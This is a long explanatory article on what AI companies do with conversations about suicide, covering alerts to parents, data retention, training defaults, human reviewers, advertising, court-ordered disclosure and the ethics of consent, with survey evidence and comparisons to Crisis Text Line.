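Outside tests of these systems are scarce, and the most recent are unfavourable to OpenAI. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, called the company's version of ChatGPT for teenagers an "unacceptable risk". The group had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that safeguards OpenAI had promised were not working as described.

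The group's criticism carries some weight because it had been willing to support the company. OpenAI consulted the group on its 2025 parental controls, and Robbie Torney, one of the group's directors, called them "a good starting point" when they came out.

The most serious finding, reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), was that the protections had not notified parents as they should. For a parent to receive an alert, the software must flag the chat, a reviewer must see signs of acute distress, and the message must arrive. If any of these steps fails, the parent receives nothing, so an outside test can't easily show whether the software or the reviewers were at fault.

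The reviewers may be unable to keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not cope with the amount of disturbing material. It is unclear whether the same group handles the alerts to parents and trusted contacts. OpenAI aims to handle Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour but has not published its actual times.

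Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published how many alerts it has sent about suicidal chats, how many people in danger its software missed, or what share of the people it flagged were in danger. These alerts are easier to check than Facebook's calls to the police were, because the company already has contact details for the parent or trusted contact it alerted and could ask them a week later whether the alert was justified and whether it helped.

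## What do AI companies do with these conversations afterwards?

AI companies mostly treat a conversation about suicide like any other. OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) may train future models on it unless the user changes a setting. Meta uses chats with Meta AI to personalise advertising, although it says it leaves out health topics. An American court has made OpenAI hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that are suing it. Much of this resembles what Crisis Text Line did with its transcripts, but the AI companies never promised users a crisis service, and most let users opt out of training.

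Suppose Nora types her message about the shop and her brother into the free version of ChatGPT in November 2026, and she has never opened the settings.

### What stays in Nora's account

Nora's conversation stays in her ChatGPT history until she deletes it. Under the 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with two large exceptions. OpenAI may keep it longer for safety, security or legal reasons, and it keeps any copy it has already de-identified and separated from her account for training. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, has the same exceptions. OpenAI revises these terms often. It issued an earlier US version on 30 April, and *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists a newer one dated 10 September.

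ChatGPT can also carry details from one conversation into the next. This was on by default in May 2025, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which compared the policies of six American developers. Memory could spare Nora from having to explain her brother's death again. But OpenAI lists conversations and saved memories as separate things to delete, so deleting the chat may not delete the memories saved from it.

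If Nora had opened a Temporary Chat before she started typing, the conversation would not have appeared in her history or been used for training, and OpenAI would have deleted it within 30 days unless it had a safety or legal reason to keep it.

Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit instead. If they turn off the Keep Activity setting or use a temporary chat, Google keeps the conversation for 72 hours. But once a human reviewer has read a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, and the user can't delete it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days, with some exceptions. Meta told users only that it keeps information as long as it needs it for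 purposes such as providing its products and protecting its interests.

### What a safety flag leaves behind

If the software flags Nora's message, OpenAI has new records about her: the flag, any decision by a reviewer and perhaps a safety summary. Its privacy policy sets no time limit for data it keeps for safety reasons, so Nora can't tell how long OpenAI will keep these records.

Anthropic says it keeps chats that its systems flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the software's scores for those chats for up to seven. A score could therefore remain for five years after the text needed to check it is deleted. A message like Nora's probably doesn't break the policy, so it is unclear whether these periods would apply to it.

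Anthropic has since widened a related clause in its privacy policy, according to ConductAtlas's comparison of the January and July 2026 versions. The January version let Anthropic train its safety software on chats flagged as possible violations, after separating them from the user's ID. The July version also covers chats flagged for "harmful content". Both versions let Anthropic link the text to the user again to enforce its rules.

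Companies have a legitimate reason to keep flagged chats for a long time. If a company deleted them after a month, nobody could later check how many alerts had been false or find out why the software had missed someone who died. Families and courts may also need the record. Those purposes require keeping the text under restricted access, but not using it for anything else.

### The people who read chats to improve the model

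People outside the small team that reviews possible emergencies may also read Nora's words. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) described the readers as outside contractors who see anonymised chats. OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information may remain.

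The same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI is likely to defend itself partly by citing its policies, since King and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Google told users in 2025 that people might review chats and advised them not to enter anything they would not want others to see. That advice is hard to follow for someone who is using the chat because they have nobody else to tell.

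Separating a chat from an account does not always hide who wrote it. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. De-identification also makes it harder to help someone at risk, because a contractor who read Nora's message weeks later, without her name, would have no direct way to reach her.

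Turning off Keep Activity stops Google's reviewers from reading a user's future chats to improve its services, unless the user sends feedback. Google may still have people read chats to protect users and the public.

### Training on chats by default

Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who criticised the Loris arrangement in 2022, and her colleagues examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Users had to look in several places to learn this, and the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. The companies usually excluded business customers' data automatically, while ordinary users had to ask.

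Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. OpenAI and Anthropic said they might de-identify data, and Amazon, Google and Meta made no such commitment in the documents the researchers read. Other companies may remove these details without saying so. King and colleagues also thought that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on chats from users aged 13 to 17, because all three allowed teenage users and none described treating their data differently. The researchers inferred this from what the documents left out, but it concerns the same group for whom OpenAI and Meta have built alerts to parents.

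While the study was under way, Anthropic went from training on consumer chats only if users had opted in to training on them unless users turn this off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), the change took effect on 8 October 2025, and chats that it may train on can now stay in its training systems for up to five years in de-identified form. Anthropic describes this as using chats "if you choose to allow us to", though its policy requires users to opt out if they don't want their chats used.

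The defaults at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not change in their 2026 policies. Users can opt out of training in the settings, or by using ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, Gemini's temporary chat or Claude's Incognito mode. Anthropic's opt-out has an exception that matters for people in distress, like Nora. If its systems flag a conversation for safety review, Anthropic uses it to improve its models even if the user has turned training off.

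This exception weakens the promise to leave a chat alone when the chat is most sensitive, but there is a case for it. Software learns to recognise people in danger from real examples, as Facebook's did, and such examples are rare. If everyone who valued privacy were left out of the training data, the software might work worse for people like them.

### Why deletion comes too late for a trained model

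Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting text. Nora's words shifted some of those numbers, and every later adjustment built on the result, but the finished model contains no file of her chat.

A model with a single number shows why it is difficult to remove a chat's effect after training. Suppose the number starts at 0, and each chat moves it a tenth of the way towards a target set by the chat's content. Nora's chat has a target of 1, so the number moves to 0.1. The next two chats each have a target of 0, so it falls to 0.09 and then to 0.081. If Nora now deletes her chat, the company can erase the text, but the number stays at 0.081. Subtracting the 0.1 that her chat added would give −0.019, which is also wrong, because the number would be 0 if she had never written. The sure way to remove her chat's effect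 is to train again without it.

Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat will not go into future training, but that it remains in models already trained and in training runs already in progress. Retraining a large model each time someone deletes a chat would be impractical. One chat normally has a tiny effect, and a model is unlikely to repeat Nora's message to a stranger. Companies do take that possibility seriously, and Anthropic trains Claude not to disclose personal data it may have picked up in training.

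Regulators can order companies to delete algorithms as well as the personal information used to train them. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the FTC did this, though none involved a large chatbot developer.

### Advertising that is meant to avoid people in distress

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and adverts they see, and the change took effect on 16 December. For example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups or adverts for boots (Meta, 2025). Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or politics to show people adverts.

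*Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reported that users could not opt out of the change. MacRumors (2025) noted that people could refuse only by no longer using the assistant, and that Meta had excluded the EU and the UK. In EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), thirty-six organisations asked the FTC to intervene, arguing that the plan conflicted with an order the agency had obtained against Facebook in 2020.

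Meta's exclusion may not cover everything in a message like Nora's. Her suicidal thoughts count as health, but her shop's closure and her brother's death are not obviously on Meta's list, although the words "such as" leave room for them. If Meta's software filed the conversation under small businesses, she might see adverts for loans. The exclusion applies only to adverts, not to the posts and videos Meta recommends.

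OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below replies on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, but not on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks but never see conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, so that adverts depend on the current chat, or they can use a free version without adverts that has fewer features and messages.

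Nora should see no adverts beside her message. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, rule out adverts beside messages about suicidal crises, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship, and several of these apply to hers. A passing reference to such a subject does not necessarily rule adverts out. If she asked for help selling her baking equipment and mentioned the funeral briefly, an advert might appear.

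OpenAI's rules govern where adverts appear. If personalisation is on, ChatGPT may also use past chats and memories to choose an advert for a later conversation. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive information about a user's mental health, but neither its help page nor its ad rules make clear whether its own software excludes a user's earlier suicidal messages when choosing an advert.

To keep adverts away from people in distress, OpenAI has to identify those people. Its software considers the subject of the conversation, how central that subject is and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. This amounts to a form of suicide-risk detection, though its only purpose is to withhold adverts.

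Mistakes matter less when software decides whether to show adverts than when it decides whether to call the police. Suppose the software checks 1,000,000 chats, of which 1,500 come from people in crisis. It withholds adverts from 95% of those and, by mistake, from 5% of the rest. Only about 3% of the chats it marks as sensitive really are. That positive predictive value would be alarming if every marked chat led to a police visit, but here the people in the roughly 50,000 wrongly marked chats just see no adverts. The 75 people in crisis whom the software misses might see an advert beside a message about wanting to die.

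But those false positives cost the company money, which gives it a reason to narrow the exclusion. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reported an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. At launch, OpenAI said adverts could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations where users seek medical, legal or financial advice. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the rules on medical advice no longer matched the launch announcement. Adverts remained barred from conversations about a person's own sensitive health condition or mental distress.

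A company can avoid some of this sorting by choosing adverts without reading the chat, or by showing none. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and will tell users if that changes. Anthropic says Claude remains free of adverts. A company that does sort chats could use each result once and discard it. OpenAI's ad rules don't cover how long it keeps the result or whether it uses it for anything else.

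The main rules on these points, as each company last described them, were:

| Assistant | Training on chats | How to refuse training | What may outlast deletion | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (May and August 2026) | On by default | Settings or Temporary Chat | De-identified training copies; data kept for safety or legal reasons | On Free and Go plans, but not in sensitive chats |
| Gemini (August 2026) | On by default | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to three years | Chats not used for adverts |
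| Claude (July 2026) | On by default | Settings or Incognito, except for flagged chats | Flagged chats for up to two years and scores for up to seven | None |
| Meta AI (May and October 2025) | On by default | No clear route | No fixed limit | Chats used since December 2025, except on listed topics |

### Research on users' distress

To estimate how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, OpenAI had to run software over their conversations. Nora would not have written her message to supply a statistic, so using it for one is secondary use, even if the purpose is good. OpenAI's US policy allows research on users' data, including in de-identified form. In July 2026 Anthropic added research on "the societal impacts of AI" to its stated purposes, along with a clause on publishing aggregated or de-identified findings.

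The arguments for such research are strong. Without OpenAI's analysis, the public would not know roughly how many people talk to a chatbot about suicide, and health services could not plan for it. A company that refused to study these conversations also could not tell whether a new model answered these people better or worse than the old one. Publishing a percentage reveals nothing about any one person, unlike giving a contractor the full text.

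The weakness is that the company decides what to study and what to publish. Giving outside researchers a sample of chats, on terms as strict as those Crisis Text Line set for academics, would make the findings more trustworthy, but more strangers would read the chats.

### Courts and police

Lawsuits can override both a user's choices and a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

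The publishers then asked for a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business and education customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). OpenAI offered instead to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that handing over the sample would invade users' privacy.

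OpenAI must remove identifying details from the logs, which go to the parties in the lawsuit, not to the public. But OpenAI's proposed search would have kept nearly all suicidal conversations out of the sample. If OpenAI's later estimate that 0.05% of messages are suicidal held in the earlier period, and each conversation had at least one message, the sample would contain at least 10,000 suicidal messages, none relevant to newspaper copyright. The publishers had reason to object to OpenAI's plan, because they would have had to trust the company they were suing to choose the evidence.

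In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If OpenAI deletes logs promptly, it protects someone like Nora but can appear to be destroying evidence.

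Police can also ask for a particular person's chats. All four companies say they may comply with valid legal demands. OpenAI adds that a subpoena may require it to keep data a user has asked it to delete. If Nora deletes her chat and the 30 days pass before any demand arrives, the company may have nothing left to hand over except the records kept for safety.

Companies also reserve the right to share chats without a legal demand. OpenAI may share them to protect users or the public, and Anthropic may share them to prevent serious harm to any person. ConductAtlas' *Safety and Legal Disclosure* quotes a Meta clause that mentions preventing death. This wording would cover a referral about Nora. OpenAI's practice is not to send police to suicidal adults, but it can change that policy without rewriting its privacy terms.

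### How far the comparison with Crisis Text Line goes

AI companies most closely resemble Crisis Text Line in how they obtain consent. Crisis Text Line inferred it from terms that few people in crisis would read, and AI companies rely on terms and default settings that Nora accepted or ignored long before her bad night. Both also use de-identification to justify further use of the data. In both cases, the speaker may be too distressed to weigh any of this.

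There are also substantial differences:

| | Crisis Text Line and Loris | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation offered | Help in a crisis | A general-purpose product |
| Who was writing | Mostly people in distress | Everyone, with a small share in distress |
| Commercial use | A charity that had promised there would be none | Companies that were commercial from the start |
| Who received the text | A separate company | Mainly the developer and its contractors |
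| Refusing the use | Texters could delete a transcript but had no separate opt-out from the licence | Opt-outs from training at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| What the software was for | Customer service | The assistant itself, including its replies to people in distress |

The AI companies have a stronger case on the last row than their critics usually allow. Training ChatGPT on Nora's chat could improve its reply to the next person who writes something similar, the kind of benefit danah boyd had in mind when she defended training counsellors on past conversations. But the same training improves a product that OpenAI sells for writing emails and computer code, and Nora can't choose to contribute only to better replies for people like her.

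The claim that assistants never offered crisis support has become weaker. A company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users, consults clinicians and invites people to name a Trusted Contact is encouraging them to expect some care. Users may reasonably read its privacy promises with that expectation, but OpenAI changed its commitment on adverts and medical advice about two months after the first adverts appeared.

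## Can a person in crisis consent to monitoring or data reuse?

A person in crisis can consent to some things, such as talking to a counsellor, but accepting terms of service at such a moment is poor evidence that they agree to any secondary use of what they write. Many ethicists accept that a rescuer may act without consent when someone's life is in immediate danger, but they disagree about who may do so and how much evidence they need. Data reuse is seldom urgent, so there is usually time to ask for consent.

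### When someone may intervene without consent

Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, imagined two bridges to work out when people must help. On the first, Alice is crossing alone when she sees Bob standing outside the railing. She talks to him, persuades him to come back and takes him to a psychiatric hospital. Most people would say that she had to try. The two philosophers explain her duty with five conditions from a medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A person must attempt a rescue if:

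1. someone else risks losing their life, health or another basic interest;
2. the rescuer's action is necessary to prevent the loss;
3. the action will probably prevent it;
4. the action poses no significant risk, cost or burden to the rescuer;
5. the expected benefit to the person in danger outweighs any harm or cost to the rescuer.

Alice's case meets all five, because Bob's life is at risk, nobody else is there and talking to him costs her very little.

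Dave's company maintains the second bridge and watches it by camera for structural faults. One day he sees Carol climb over the railing. He must call the emergency services, as anyone would have to. But he has no duty to watch for suicidal people around the clock or keep a rescue team ready, because nobody can expect a private company to pay for that.

Halsband and Heinrichs compare Facebook to Dave. They argue that it must tell the authorities about emergencies it becomes aware of but has no duty to search for them. Friends owe one another more than strangers do, and Mark Zuckerberg had described Facebook's users as a community of friends, but they replied that millions of people who have never met are not friends in that sense. They also considered whether Facebook owed its users more because social media might cause suicidal thoughts, and judged the evidence too sparse. This last argument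 for a greater duty may apply more strongly to the makers of AI assistants, because ChatGPT replies to the person in danger and its replies may make things better or worse, whereas Dave never spoke to Carol.

Doing more than duty requires is not always admirable either. Suppose Dave installs better cameras, has staff watch them day and night, and drives to the bridge himself instead of calling for help. He means well, but he isn't trained like a rescue worker or bound by the same confidentiality rules, and most people who survive a suicide attempt don't want many others to know about it. He should offer his cameras to the public services and let them decide what to do. For the same reason, Halsband and Heinrichs did not regard Facebook's programme as a praiseworthy step beyond duty.

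Halsband and Heinrichs would still let a company help if it passed two tests for paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. There must be no morally better alternative, and the method must restrict people's autonomy as little as possible. Scanning for suicide risk might pass the first test because it can reach people who never tell a doctor, but nobody can know until independent experts have checked how well the software works and whether it works worse for minorities. The company could show its methods to regulators in confidence, as drug makers do. To pass the second test, its reviewers would need to keep users' names secret, as health workers must, and its terms might need to say explicitly that it may call the emergency services. They also thought governments had a duty to create such a framework, and criticised the EU for keeping Facebook's system out altogether.

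The five conditions weigh the benefit to the person in danger against the burden on the rescuer, but leave out the harm to people who were never in danger. If Alice mistakes a sightseer for someone suicidal, she wastes a minute of his time. A company that makes the same mistake may send the police. In the earlier worked example, the company made about six such mistakes for each correct alarm, even after human review.

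### Can a company that sees the danger look away?

Defenders of intervention can reply that a company that already knows about a danger is no longer a bystander. Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, recount the death of Ronnie McNutt during a Facebook livestream in 2020. His friend John Steen had repeatedly reported the video to Facebook without success. Few people would accept that a company in that position could leave the matter to someone else.

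American law has a similar principle for therapists. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes the Tarasoff case, in which a patient killed a woman whom nobody had warned. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that mental health professionals must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a client seriously threatens. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that AI companies should also have a duty to protect or warn.

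Halsband and Heinrichs already accept much of this, since they hold that Dave must call for help once he has seen Carol. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as seeing. A reviewer who has read a detailed suicide plan for that night knows roughly what Dave knows, while a high score from software is much weaker evidence. A therapist in a Tarasoff case has also met the client, and the danger is to somebody else. If the duty began only when a company knew of a danger, a cautious company could avoid the duty by not scanning.

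The argument is convincing for clear emergencies that a human reviewer has checked. Even then, the company may not have to call the police. It could ask the user what is happening or alert someone the user has chosen.

### The argument from autonomy

Kennedy and Ramirez object to the assumption behind nearly every such system that a wish to die is always a symptom of mental illness and therefore irrational. They agree that it often is, and that preventing those deaths is a good goal. But they argue that some people, such as a patient with a terminal illness, can give understandable reasons for wanting to die, and that some countries recognise this by allowing assisted dying. To judge a particular case, a reviewer would need to know whether the person was thinking clearly, saw their situation realistically and had a wish to die that fitted their values. Facebook's software could not provide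 this information because, for privacy reasons, it looked at features of the post and not of the person.

Kennedy and Ramirez also worry that one company's software applies one culture's view of suicide to users everywhere. They distinguish "soft touch" responses that people can ignore, such as showing a helpline, from "hard touch" responses that they can't, such as sending the police. They have far fewer objections to soft touch responses, but note that Facebook's users could not opt out of the screening that led to them.

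If reviewers can't tell whether a wish to die is considered or the product of a passing crisis, they also have a reason to prefer a response that leaves the person alive to decide. Maar (2022), in *É para o seu próprio bem*, defends brief and limited intervention even when someone seems to be acting autonomously, partly because many suicidal people are ambivalent and may be asking for help. Maar still criticises the detection tools for their lack of consent and transparency. This defence justifies a conversation or a short delay much better than it justifies what can follow a referral, such as days of forced hospital care for someone who was never in danger.

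### Why accepting the terms is not enough

An emergency can excuse a rescuer for acting without consent, because there is no time to ask and the person in danger stands to benefit, but neither reason usually applies to data reuse.

To give informed consent, a person has to know what they are agreeing to, be able to weigh it up and be free to refuse. Distress alone does not make someone incapable of deciding. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, presumes that adults can make their own decisions. It bases capacity on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular choice, so someone can be capable of one decision and not another. When Nora texts a crisis line about her shop and her brother, she may be quite able to decide that she wants to talk, but it is much harder for her to consider at that moment whether a company she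 has never heard of may one day use her words to build software.

Even if a person in crisis were capable of consenting, she would have little information and no real choice. Few people in her state would read the document containing the relevant clause, and if she rejects the terms she doesn't get help. Under the GDPR, consent is suspect when an organisation makes a service conditional on agreeing to data use that the service doesn't need. danah boyd, who defended several uses of Crisis Text Line's data, never claimed that accepting the terms amounted to consent.

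Users of AI assistants usually accepted the terms when they were well, so their capacity to consent is less of a problem. But when Nora opened her account to plan a menu, she could not have known that she would later tell the chatbot she wanted to die. A chatbot that seems empathetic can also lead people to reveal more than they intended. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more with chatbots that seemed empathetic, including one who had talked at length about grieving for their father. Most did nothing to protect their privacy in those conversations.

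### Alternatives to accepting terms

An opt-out lets an organisation use everyone's data unless they object. It suits people who know their data is being used and are well enough to look for the setting, so it works worst for people in crisis. Someone who never objects may not know that they can.

Deletion on request has the same weakness, and it often comes too late to reach de-identified copies or trained models.

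Asking again after the crisis solves more of these problems. A week later, a crisis line could text Nora to ask whether researchers may use her conversation, and treat silence as a refusal. She would be calmer, and the question could name a specific use. But the text might upset her, or a violent partner might read it on her phone. The service would also have to keep her number linked to the transcript, and people who had died or changed their numbers could not answer. If 1,000 texters received the question and 150 agreed, the sample would be small and would probably over-represent people who had recovered and liked the service.

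American research rules let ethics boards waive consent if asking everyone is impractical, the study carries minimal risk, and it meets other conditions. A board can weigh risks that a texter might not think of, but its approval replaces the texter's judgement with that of experts. Review also helps only if the organisation has to seek it. Crisis Text Line had an ethics committee but did not consult it about Loris.

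In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test for privacy violations that does not depend mainly on consent. Nissenbaum argued that each social setting has its own norms about who may share what information, with whom and on what terms. Under this test, a new use violates privacy if it breaks those norms, even if the information was already public or the person had clicked "accept".

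Nora told a counsellor about her suicidal thoughts, in confidence, to get help. If another counsellor reads the conversation on the next shift, the recipient changes but the terms on which she shared it don't. Using it to train counsellors departs slightly from those terms, though it still serves the purpose of helping people in crisis. Giving it to a company that makes customer-service software changes both the recipient and the purpose. The test therefore distinguishes between uses of Crisis Text Line's data that the terms of service all permitted.

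The test is harder to apply to AI assistants because people haven't settled what an assistant is. Someone may treat ChatGPT as a diary, a therapist or a search engine, and each has different norms. The test could also block useful changes just because they are new, so Nissenbaum allowed new uses that serve the values of the setting better than the old practice. Medical research on crisis conversations might qualify, particularly with an ethics board's approval.

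A rule limiting what the data can be used for is probably the best place to start, because it protects even people who never read the terms, open the settings or answer a follow-up. Consent after the crisis could then cover uses less related to the help the person sought.

### Does removing names remove the need for consent?

Organisations often say they don't need consent for de-identified data. The GDPR gives them some support, since it does not apply to truly anonymous data. They also have a practical argument, since nobody could produce statistics such as OpenAI's estimate if each person counted had to agree first.

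Part of the answer is that conversations are hard to make anonymous. But even if software made Nora impossible to recognise, some critics of the Loris arrangement would still object, because they think the use itself was wrong. Similarly, if a therapist sold clients' stories to a television writer with every detail changed, no client would be embarrassed, but most would feel betrayed, because they spoke to get help and the therapist used their pain to make money.

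Using someone's data in a way they never discover may not harm them, but the practice can harm others if it becomes known and people stop asking for help. De-identification reduces the risk of exposure, so it can justify asking for less consent when the new use is close to the original purpose. It doesn't justify this when the new use is far from that purpose, because removing identifiers doesn't change what the data is used for.

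### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that more people support detection in general than would agree to have their own posts analysed. For *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 British social media users, 62% of whom had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. If software could reliably spot depression from Facebook posts, 60% would support using it to direct people to charities' services. Only 44% would agree to the analysis of their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable with it without being asked.

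Participants' comfort depended only somewhat on who would benefit from the analysis. On a scale of 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral, they rated their comfort at 2.44 if the analysis helped brands to advertise and 2.79 if it helped mental health charities. Human review prevents many false alarms, but participants were less comfortable with a person reading their posts (2.25) than an algorithm reading them (2.68). The survey recruited partly through mental health charities, including Samaritans, so it doesn't represent the public.

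People were more willing to share data with their own health provider. Penfold, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptability of linking individual credit, financial, and public records data to healthcare*, asked members of an American health plan whether it could combine their medical records with information about events such as bankruptcy or divorce to predict suicide risk. About 65% of the 743 respondents were willing. The best predictor of willingness was trust in the plan to protect the data. Both the willing group and the more private group preferred to be asked for permission every time the plan used their data, rather than once, and both disliked alerts that went to an emergency contact as well as a doctor. Only 9.6% of those invited took part, and they may have trusted the plan more than those who didn't.

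People with experience of suicide have mixed views on detection. In the willing group, 49% had attempted suicide or been affected by someone else's attempt, compared with 37% of the private group. *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* asked 59 people who had attempted suicide about using search histories to detect risk. Two-thirds thought it could be useful, 58% worried about mistakes and their consequences, and 32% worried about privacy. One had no objection if it was done properly, but added, "I wouldn't want the SWAT team to show up at my door". In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, most patients favoured software that scored their medical records, and many of the reluctant ones described past coercive treatment.

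Crisis lines risk losing callers if they use technology that people oppose. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* (Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,300 members of the Australian public and 553 people who had contacted Lifeline, the national crisis service. About a third opposed using AI to collect information about callers, for example to measure their distress, and about half said they would be less likely to use the service if it did. Many assumed that a machine would replace the counsellor, which Lifeline had no plans to do, so a clear explanation might reduce the opposition. The researchers collected these answers in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

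The newest study, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or advice. When asked how a chatbot should respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, they most often preferred that it acknowledge the person's feelings and then show crisis resources. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

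The researchers calculated a score that was positive if a participant preferred crisis resources or a human to further conversation with the chatbot. It averaged 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had them, and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. On average, then, the people at highest risk had almost no preference either way. About a fifth of all participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was afraid that going into hospital would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care.

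These answers don't settle what a company should do, because people were imagining a crisis and may want something else during one. But they suggest that a system designed around the preferences of people who are well will bring in outsiders too quickly for the people it is meant to help.

### Consent given in advance

Advance consent avoids some of these difficulties by asking people while they are well. Psychiatry has used the idea for decades in advance directives, which record the treatment a person would want in a later crisis. A French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, offered 196 people with mental illness help in writing a directive and compared them with 198 who did not get it. Over the next year, hospitals admitted 27% of the first group and 40% of the second against their will.

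According to *Advance decision-making in mental health*, trials of similar plans have produced mixed results, and even in research projects only about 30–50% of eligible people make one. In the French trial, 55% of those offered help wrote a directive, and 27% of those who wrote one used it in a crisis during the year. Some of those who didn't use theirs may have had no crisis, but *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* notes that directives are often hard to access when people need them.

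A self-binding directive goes further, because the person agrees in advance to treatment they may refuse when ill, and can't withdraw that agreement during the crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

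*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) found that 77% of 932 British people with bipolar disorder thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Among supporters who explained why, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. This is good evidence against the view that overruling someone in a crisis always disrespects them. But 40% of the opponents who gave reasons said that their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell. Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity mailing list responded. Bipolar disorder also tends to come in distinct episodes that people learn to recognise, and someone facing a first crisis has no such experience.

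ChatGPT's Trusted Contact is a much weaker commitment, because the user can cancel it even in a crisis and has agreed only to a message asking a friend to check in. Few of the objections to forced treatment therefore apply to it.

Advance consent also misses many of the people most at risk, because some never expect a crisis and others, like Sophie Rottenberg, have told nobody. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% had used AI instead of talking to a person because they did not want to burden anyone, and such people may be slow to name a contact. AI was the only support for 16% of participants, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

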